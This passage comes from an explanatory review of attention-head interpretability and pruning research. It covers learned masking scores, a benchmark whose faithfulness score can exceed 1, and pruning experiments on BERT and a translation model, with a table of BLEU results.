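$$\alpha_h = \sigma(s_h + c_k), \qquad \sum_h \alpha_h = k$$

where $s_h$ is the component's score, $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and $c_k$ is set so that the strengths add up to $k$. A component with a strength of 0.7 keeps 70% of its own output and takes the other 30% from a different prompt. Training then adjusts the scores to make the original answer more likely.

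This method accounts for backup components because it tests components together. But as with learned gates, it can still rank one of two interchangeable heads at the bottom.

The benchmark can also give a higher score to a less accurate description of the model. It compares how strongly the kept components favour the correct answer with how strongly the full model does, so a faithful copy would score about 1. Arora and colleagues' method scored 5.6 on a hidden test set, which means the components it kept favour the correct answer much more strongly than the full model does. The next-best entry scored 1.95. A ranking can score above 1 by leaving out heads that lower the correct answer's score, even though those heads affect what the full model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which is part of why they added the measure in the table.

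### Importance and pruning

Removing heads at random can also do very little harm if the model is trained again afterwards. *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads* (Budhraja, Pande and colleagues, 2020) tested this on BERT and a translation model, each with 144 heads. Removing 60% of the translation model's heads lowered its score by at most 0.15 BLEU points across two language pairs. Removing 87%, which left one head per layer in each kind of attention, lowered it by at most 1.62 points. In BERT, removing half the heads lowered accuracy by an average of 0.9 percentage points over four tasks.

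Budhraja and colleagues also tested whether it helped to spare the layers that Voita and colleagues had found most important for translation. The table compares removing heads mainly from those layers with removing them mainly from other layers. The English–Russian model scored 29.09 with all its heads.

| Share of heads removed | Mainly from other layers | Mainly from important layers |
|---|---|---|
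| 25% | 29.62 | 29.43 |
| 40% | 29.17 | 29.57 |
| 50% | 29.01 | 29.35 |
| 60% | 28.99 | 28.78 |
| 75% | 28.48 | 28.35 |

Budhraja and colleagues found that sparing the important layers during pruning made little difference and was sometimes worse. They conclude that interpreting heads does little to guide pruning. But they judged importance only by a head's location in the model and didn't score heads individually, so their result doesn't conflict with JadAllah and colleagues' finding that gradient scores usually beat random choice. Location also had some effect in BERT, where removing all the heads in the middle layers did more harm than removing all those in the same number of outer layers in 14 of 16 comparisons.

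The extra training matters more for interpreting these results. The translation model trained for another 30 passes through the data and BERT for another 10, which was long enough that the remaining heads could have learned to do what the removed ones did. The changes during BERT's retraining were spread fairly evenly across the remaining heads. Without retraining, Michel and colleagues' translation model got much worse after losing more than about 20% of its heads. Removing 12% of the heads from Mishra's distilled 1.5B model halved its accuracy, even when Mishra chose them by the better of the two scores.

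A head can be essential to the finished model but easy to replace through retraining. If a strong model keeps more of its performance than a weak one after pruning and retraining, it may be better at relearning, and the heads it lost may have been just as useful as the weak model's. Testing both pruned models before and after retraining would help to separate better relearning from less useful heads, but it would require a new training run for every set of heads removed.
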